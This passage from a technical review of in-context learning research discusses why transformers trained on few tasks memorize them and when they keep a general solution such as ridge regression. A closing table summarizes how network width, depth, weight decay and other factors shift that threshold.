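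In the urn experiments, Wurgaft and colleagues had to train for 2 million steps at M = 256 and 10 million at M = 512 to observe the switch. If each further doubling of M also took five times as many steps, the switch would take more than a billion steps with 4,096 urns.

A lack of data can't explain this delay, because 10 million steps supplied about 23 million draws for each free number in the 512 urns.

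Cagnetta and Christensen conclude that transience is inevitable without regularization for a sufficiently expressive network in the limit of unlimited data. The general solution could therefore last if the network is too small to compute the memorizing predictor, if gradient descent never reaches that predictor, or if regularization penalizes it. Gibson and colleagues trained with a small weight decay, so all three remain possible in their experiments.

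### Why regression networks stay with ridge

Carroll and colleagues faced the same question in regression. Their account predicts that dMMSE eventually replaces ridge above the threshold, but ridge persisted. They consider four possible reasons and reach no firm conclusion.

**Capacity.** A network will leave ridge only if its approximation of dMMSE has a lower loss than ridge. At some M, even the best approximation that a given architecture can compute will not be accurate enough. To explain these experiments, this would have to happen at about 256 tasks. Carroll and colleagues do not rule this out, but they note that their main network has 2.65 million weights. The regression vectors for 256 tasks contain 2,048 numbers, so the network has more than a thousand weights for each number. In the Markov chain network at M₂*, each weight would have to account for about seven numbers.

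The count is not decisive, because computing dMMSE also requires comparing the examples with every stored vector, which may take more weights than storing the vectors. But the results of Raventós and colleagues also make a simple storage limit unlikely. In their largest model, the threshold rose from about 16,000 tasks at d = 8 to about 66,000 at d = 32. Storing that many tasks would take about 130,000 numbers at d = 8 and 2.1 million at d = 32, yet the network was the same size. If a full memory had set the threshold at d = 8, the threshold should have fallen as each task became larger. However, networks just below the threshold do not necessarily store every task, and the longer contexts at higher d may have helped them.

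Networks with larger M come closest to ridge later in training, so they may need more steps to move away from it. However, Carroll and colleagues note that, near the threshold, the closest approach happens long before training ends. The network with M = 362 was still near ridge more than 120,000 steps after its closest approach.

It is unclear how much the threshold would rise with longer runs. The regression runs were short compared with those of the urn networks, which needed far more than 150,000 steps at M = 256. But extra data did not change the threshold of the small regression model that Raventós and colleagues trained.

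A network may lose plasticity, the ability to change its solution, partway through training. Carroll and colleagues point to the late fall in the LLC, because in an earlier regression transformer the collapse of weights during such a fall concentrated the computation in a few dimensions of the residual stream. The diversity threshold is very roughly the value of M at which the training step where the network is closest to ridge begins to overlap with this fall. A network that has not left ridge before the collapse may be less able to leave it afterwards.

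The evidence is only that both changes happen in the same stretch of training, possibly for unrelated reasons. One could test the idea by saving copies of a network trained on unlimited tasks before and after the collapse, then continuing to train both on 64 tasks. If the earlier copy moved to dMMSE much faster, that would be direct evidence of lost plasticity.

Raventós and colleagues called the way a finished network uses its context "non-Bayesian". Carroll and colleagues suggest that the term may instead describe training, since the network does not change as the posterior would when data accumulate. This fourth explanation is more a description than a mechanism. No experiment yet supports it directly, but it remains if the other three fail.

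The four reasons can also act together. Memorizing reduces the loss less for a network near its capacity, so the network would learn to memorize more slowly and might still be near the ridge solution when its weights collapse. Carroll and colleagues trained without weight decay, so explicit regularization can't be part of the explanation in their case.

### What moves the boundary

If capacity sets the threshold, larger networks should memorize more tasks. Most of the experiments agree, but the size of the effect varies widely.

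In the Markov chain experiments of Park and colleagues, networks with an embedding four times as wide needed about 16 times as many chains to generalize. These networks also had roughly 16 times as many weights, because most of a transformer's weights are in matrices whose size grows with the square of the width. This fits the idea that the number of chains a network can memorize is proportional to its number of weights. However, if Park and colleagues used each network's best checkpoint here, as they did for their main threshold, the result is weaker evidence about whether the general solution lasts.

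In Carroll and colleagues' regression networks, the threshold rose only slightly over the same fourfold range of widths, which is another reason to doubt that capacity explains it.

Wurgaft and colleagues widened only the MLP layers, from 32 to 512 units, in networks with a 64-dimensional residual stream. The wider networks memorized more, and the boundary between the two phases moved to higher M. This fits the decoder bottleneck that Gibson and colleagues found, because both experiments indicate that MLP layers limit how much a network can memorize.

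*General-Purpose In-Context Learning by Meta-Learning Transformers* (Kirsch, Harrison and colleagues, 2022) found the opposite effect of size, as larger models generalized from fewer tasks. The tasks were image classification problems, for which a general method may be much harder to compute than counting or ridge regression. A small network may then fail to learn the general method at all, so extra weights would help generalization more than memorization. This would reconcile the results, but no experiment has tested it by varying both network size and the difficulty of the general method.

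Adding states makes Markov chains harder to memorize. A ten-state chain has 90 free transition probabilities and a 20-state chain has 380, so a network with fixed capacity should be able to store only about a quarter as many of the larger chains. But bigram inference needs more context to estimate a larger matrix, which increases the advantage of memorizing. In Park and colleagues' experiments, the phases that appeared depended on the number of states and on tokenization, which is how a sequence is encoded as the network's input.

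The learning-rate schedule can make a solution look permanent, whether the rate falls to zero, as in the runs of Raventós and colleagues, or stays constant, as in the urn networks that leveled off early. Earlier experiments had often used weight decay to make transience appear in a reasonable time. Wurgaft and colleagues found that annealing the learning rate in proportion to the inverse square root of the number of steps was enough, although its effect faded in the longest runs.

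In the table, "up" means that memorization extends to larger M, so a network needs more tasks to keep the general solution.

| Change | Direction of the boundary | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding four times as wide, Markov chains | up, about 16 times | Park and colleagues |
| Embedding four times as wide, regression | up slightly | Carroll and colleagues |
| Wider MLP layers | up | Wurgaft and colleagues |
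| Deeper decoder in the small retrieval network | up, 10 times or more | Gibson and colleagues |
| Larger model, image classification | down | Kirsch and colleagues |
| Learned instead of rotary position embeddings | up, from 64 to 256 chains | Park and colleagues |
| More states | phases change, with competing effects on the boundary | Park and colleagues |
| Different tokenization | phases change | Park and colleagues |
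| Higher input dimension, regression | up, roughly in proportion | Raventós and colleagues |
| Stronger weight decay | down | Raventós and colleagues |
| Slow learning-rate annealing | up for a given number of steps | Wurgaft and colleagues |

The sizes of these effects are not directly comparable because the researchers define the boundary differently. Only the estimates of M₂* are meant to predict where the boundary would be after unlimited training.
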